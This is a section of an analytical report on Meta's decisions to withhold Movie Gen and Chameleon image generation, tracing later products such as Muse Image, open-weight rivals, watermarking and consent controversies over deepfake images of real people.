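### Movie Gen in Meta's apps

Movie Gen's weights stayed private, so its later history is mostly about products. After the Blumhouse pilot in October 2024, the next news came in December, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a video in which his clothes and surroundings kept changing and he briefly became a Muppet-like character. He said Meta was "hoping to bring this to Instagram next year", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI video editing features are coming to Instagram next year* (2024). OpenAI had released its own video generator to subscribers days earlier, and Engadget doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

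Meta launched its first generative video editor in June 2025, in the United States and more than a dozen other countries. It was available in the Meta AI app, on the Meta AI website and in Edits, Meta's video-editing app. Users chose from more than 50 preset prompts to transform ten seconds of footage, for example by turning it into a comic book or changing its lighting. Meta called the tool "inspired by our Movie Gen models" but, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video editing but holds back on full features*, had not confirmed whether those models ran it.

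The preset menu made the tool much easier to police because users couldn't type a request for a fake nude, although they could still upload footage of someone else. The ten-second limit would also have saved money. If a model of Movie Gen's design ran the tool, a ten-second clip at 16 frames a second would use 46,080 tokens instead of the 73,728 in a 16-second clip, and each pass would take slightly less than half the arithmetic. On the earlier rough estimate, processor time would fall from about 45 minutes to about 22. That is still expensive for a free feature, and Meta promised to keep it free only "for a limited time".

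In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated clips where users could also make and remix videos. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes," considers using Google's Gemini for ads* reports that Meta relied on outside companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs for the launch while its own video models were still in development. A year earlier, Al-Dahle had called Movie Gen the most advanced video system Meta knew of.

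Movie Gen may still have been too slow, or competitors may have overtaken it. Either would support the product reasons Meta gave in 2024. But if Meta had kept the weights private to protect a commercial lead, it had much less reason to do so once it was using other companies' models, and it still did not publish the weights. Concern about misuse or training data could explain this. So could neglect, since preparing an old model for release takes work and brings little benefit.

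The table compares what Meta said in 2024 and 2025 with what followed.

| Date | What Meta said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | It was not releasing Chameleon's image generation "at this time" | No known release by Meta |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen would come to Meta's products in 2025 | An editor "inspired by" Movie Gen in June 2025 |
| December 2024 | It hoped to bring open-ended video editing to Instagram in 2025 | Preset edits made in other Meta apps and shared to Instagram, then restyling tools in Instagram Stories from October 2025 |
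| June 2025 | Users would be able to edit videos with their own text prompts later that year | Unclear whether this arrived on time |

Meta only partly kept its promise of a product in 2025. It released a limited version of Movie Gen's editing to the public, but nothing under the Movie Gen name that could make a clip with sound from a description or put a person into a video from one photograph.

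### The models Meta launched in 2026

Meta planned to release a new image and video model, codenamed Mango, in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta preps Mango and Avocado AI models for 2026*. On 7 July it launched Muse Image and previewed Muse Video, which may be what Mango became. People could use Muse Image in the Meta AI app and website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in some countries.

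Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) reported that Muse Image ranked second and Muse Video third on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their outputs. Meta acknowledged that Muse Video still had trouble matching sound to picture and getting the physics of fast movement right. The Movie Gen team had listed similar faults in 2024.

Meta wrote that Muse Video was "coming soon". On 5 November, Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* described a feature that turns a user's avatar into a dancing video for Instagram Stories. This feature may be an early use of Muse Video.

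Meta did not offer the weights of either model. It returned to large open-weight releases in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and long tasks. In one of Meta's tests, this model used a video-editing program to review footage frame by frame, find the strongest moments and crop them. Anyone can therefore download a Meta model that examines and edits video, but the models that generate pictures and video stay on Meta's servers.

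In June 2024, Meta released a version of Chameleon that could take in images but not generate them. Its 2026 arrangement is similar but harder to circumvent. Meta published one model and withheld the others, so users don't have Muse Image's weights and can't unlock image generation by removing a block.

### What other developers published

Other developers went on to release open-weight models with capabilities similar to those Meta had withheld. The table lists some of the main releases and how long after Meta's decision each one came, counting from 18 June 2024 for Chameleon and 4 October 2024 for Movie Gen.

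| Weights published | Model and developer | What it makes | Time since Meta's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | FLUX.1, Black Forest Labs | Images from text | 6 weeks (Chameleon) |
| October 2024 | Mochi 1, Genmo | Low-resolution video from text | Under 3 weeks (Movie Gen) |
| December 2024 | HunyuanVideo, Tencent | Video from text | 2 months (Movie Gen) |
| January 2025 | Janus-Pro, DeepSeek | Text and images from one network | 7 months (Chameleon) |
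| February 2025 | Step-Video-T2V, StepFun | Video from text | 4 months (Movie Gen) |
| February 2025 | Wan 2.1, Alibaba | Video from text or a picture | Nearly 5 months (Movie Gen) |
| May 2025 | HunyuanCustom, Tencent | Video of a particular person from a photograph | 7 months (Movie Gen) |
| January 2026 | LTX-2, Lightricks | Video with matching sound, including speech | 15 months (Movie Gen) |

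Janus-Pro is the closest to Chameleon in design because a single network takes in and produces both text and images. Its images were only 384 by 384 pixels, and people who just wanted a good image generator had little reason to choose it over FLUX.1.

Step-Video-T2V is the most direct comparison with Movie Gen. Both models have 30 billion parameters, and StepFun, the Chinese company that developed Step-Video-T2V, tested it on the video benchmark that Meta had released in place of Movie Gen. StepFun reported that the two models performed about equally well, although Step-Video-T2V's clips had a lower resolution. StepFun ran this test itself, as Meta had done with its own comparisons, but the result suggests that by February 2025 anyone with suitable hardware could download a model close to Movie Gen's basic video model.

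Wan 2.1 probably mattered more to ordinary users. Its smallest version has 1.3 billion parameters and needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Movie Gen's weights alone would have taken up about 60 gigabytes.

### How long a delay, and was it useful?

If Meta had released Movie Gen in October 2024, the public would have had an open video model of that quality perhaps two to four months sooner. The delay was about seven months for making videos of a chosen person and over a year for video with sound. These figures are rough, and the delay was probably shorter in practice for most people, unless outside engineers would have quickly made a version small enough for home computers.

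Meta may also have shortened the delay by publishing its methods. Tencent must have started HunyuanVideo well before Meta's paper appeared, so the paper can't account for that model, but it may have helped later projects.

A delay of a few months is useful if, for example, platforms use it to improve their detectors or legislators use it to pass laws against fake sexual images. In the United States, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It made publishing such images of real people without their consent a federal crime, including when AI made them, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. By then people had been able to download HunyuanVideo for five months. Withholding Movie Gen kept one more tool out of circulation before the law passed, but it couldn't delay the release of others.

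Withholding Chameleon's image generation does not seem to have delayed public access to such tools. Stable Diffusion had been available since 2022, FLUX.1 followed six weeks after Meta released Chameleon, and the version of Chameleon made outside Meta arrived at about the same time.

Neither decision did much to limit what people can obtain today. Someone with a good graphics card can download and run models that make still images, silent video, video of a particular person, and video with speech. Developers can withhold the weights of new models, as Alibaba did when it launched Wan 2.5 in September 2025, but people who have the earlier versions can keep using and sharing them.

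Most of the leading open video models came from Chinese companies. In February 2025 Meta called open-sourcing AI essential to American leadership, but it left much of that work in video to others. This is a drawback by Meta's own standards, though it would be a poor reason to publish a model that Meta considered dangerous.

### Meta's own responsibility

The availability of other tools doesn't settle whether Meta was right. A company can reasonably refuse to supply something harmful even if customers can get it elsewhere. If someone made a fake sexual video with a downloaded copy of Movie Gen, Meta would have supplied the model, which it has not done when someone uses Wan.

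But this argument is about Meta's conduct and does little for the person in the video, who suffers the same harm whichever company built the model. Withholding a model protects that person only if the offender, without it, gives up, makes fewer videos or makes less convincing ones. Withholding Movie Gen may have had this effect for a few months in 2024 and 2025, but it is much less likely to do so now.

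When Meta keeps a model on its own servers, it can filter what people make, suspend their accounts and label every picture, so it also takes on a continuing responsibility. Pictures made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on its website carry Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Meta says survives cropping, compression and screenshots. Meta has previewed a tool that lets people check a picture for the watermark.

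Labelling is much less reliable when people can download a model's weights, even if the developer builds the label into the model. *The Stable Signature* (2023), by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, described a way to train an image generator so that every picture it makes contains a label. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues, showed that someone with the weights could retrain the generator to leave the label out. Users of Muse Image can't do this, because the generator runs on Meta's computers.

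According to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*, critics of Content Seal argued that it may show where an image came from but doesn't stop anyone from making it. The Decoder also questioned whether an invisible mark would satisfy the European Union's deepfake rules, which require a label that people can recognise.

A company that keeps control of its model may still not use that control well. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women on the social network X without needing to download anything. xAI could have blocked the requests from the start, but it introduced serious restrictions only after a public outcry.

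Meta faced a milder version of this problem with Muse Image. Constantin (2026), in *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model*, reported that users could generate images of friends from their public Instagram posts just by mentioning the account's username in a prompt. The Decoder explained that the person in the photographs did not have to agree, that Meta had turned the feature on by default for public accounts, and that opting out did not delete images already made.

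Someone who wanted to make an unwanted picture of a real person with an open-weight model would have to find photographs of that person and set up the software. Meta did both for its users, so in this respect its product made the task easier than a downloadable model would have. Its filters should still stop many of the worst pictures. Meta told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

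Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that the company was getting a lot of feedback and being thoughtful about it. Meta could have switched the feature off for everyone that day, but it had not changed the policy when Axios published its report three days after the launch.
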